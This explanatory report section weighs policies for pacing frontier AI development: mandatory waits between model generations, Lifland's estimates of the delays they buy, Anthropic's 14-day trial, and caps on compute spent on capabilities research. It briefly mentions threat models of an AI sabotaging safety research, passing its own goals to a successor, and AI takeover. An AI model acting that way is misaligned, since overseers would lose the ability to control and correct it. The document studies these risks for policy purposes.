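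The wait sets a minimum for what Ord calls the generation time. If each new model helps to build the next, a 60-day wait allows at most about six generations a year, and a 90-day wait at most four. Singular growth would require generation times to shrink towards zero, so a strictly enforced wait would rule it out, unless a single generation could bring an unlimited gain. The wait would still allow very large gains in each generation.

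Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, used the group's forecasting model to estimate how much time the waits would gain. The table gives his median estimates, which he considers highly uncertain.

| Wait | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90 days | About 2 months | 3.5–5 months |

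The delay before AI research is fully automated is thus about as long as a single wait, even if several generations of models come first. One likely reason is that researchers keep working with the previous model while they wait. Lifland's estimate for the longer wait also generously assumes that it starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement in a model.

Anthropic has adopted the 14-day version as an experiment, with an exemption for safety work. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers this hopelessly inadequate. He reasons that if critical levels of capability were six generations away, six 14-day waits would add up to 12 weeks at most. Lifland thinks the short wait is useful practice but wants longer ones. In August, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, had suggested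 letting companies use only models that finished training about nine months earlier. They argued that this would also delay when an AI could sabotage research or pass its own goals on to its successor.

Industry critics object to the power such a law would give officials. Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, calls the regulator the plan's single point of failure, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). He says that Amodei writes for pages about aligning AI but never discusses aligning the people who could switch it off. He also says that leading companies with large legal teams would write the rules to keep others out. Other commentators noted that Google had released four Gemini 4 models since mid-October, so a company that waits alone may fall behind. Amodei writes that American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

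A waiting period doesn't fully remove the measurement problem either, because someone has to decide which models are "significantly" more capable. A developer could avoid the wait by releasing a series of improvements that are each too small to be significant. Comparing each model with the last one that completed a wait would prevent this. The comparison needs only a threshold on a capability scale, so it is less sensitive to changes in how the scale spaces past models than a ratio of two rates is.

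Lifland's model also suggests that what a pause covers matters as much as how long it lasts. He estimates that Anthropic's six-week delay of its next main training run pushes back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because research continues in the meantime. He thinks the model slightly understates the effect, but a trigger that stopped only large training runs would still achieve little. It would also have to cover experiments and the use of AI in research.

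### Caps on research computation

The AI Futures Project prefers to limit one of the inputs to AI research. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that companies log every job that runs on their chips, classify it by purpose and publish the totals after an independent audit. A company would convert hours on different kinds of chip into hours on one standard chip so that they could be added up. In the paper's example, a company spends 64 per cent of its computation on making AI more capable. The proposal would cap this share at 15 per cent and let the company use the rest for customers or safety research.

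They reason that any slowdown has to reduce the inputs to AI development or make companies use them less efficiently, and that verified figures would let competitors trust a company that says it is slowing down. They roughly estimate that a cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, by a year. They expect a year to be too short to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use it to agree on something more durable.

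Hours of computation have a true zero and a natural unit, so the cap avoids most problems with capability scales. The difficulty is deciding which jobs count toward it. Larsen and Dean include anything that makes AI more capable, even if it also improves safety, and admit that a crisp definition is hard to give. A narrower definition would let companies relabel capabilities research as safety work, but the broad one could discourage safety research that also makes models more useful. Their proposal relies on both AI and people to classify the jobs, and they are not very confident in the details.

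A cap on the share also weakens as companies buy chips. If a company's total computation triples every year, after about 16 months 15 per cent of the new total will equal 64 per cent of the original one. Better algorithms shorten that time further. A METR employee who writes as Tenobrus, quoted by thezvi, makes a related argument for using perplexity as a measure, which is that much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using computation more efficiently, and a count of computation misses this.

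Lifland and colleagues' August proposal combines the two approaches. Companies would have to devote a minimum share of their computation to customers, perhaps 70 per cent, and another to openly published safety work, perhaps 25 per cent. The government would track capabilities with an index such as the ECI, including some private benchmarks that companies could not prepare for, and adjust the shares if progress was faster than intended. A false alarm would reduce a company's research computation by a few percentage points until the next measurement, instead of stopping its work.
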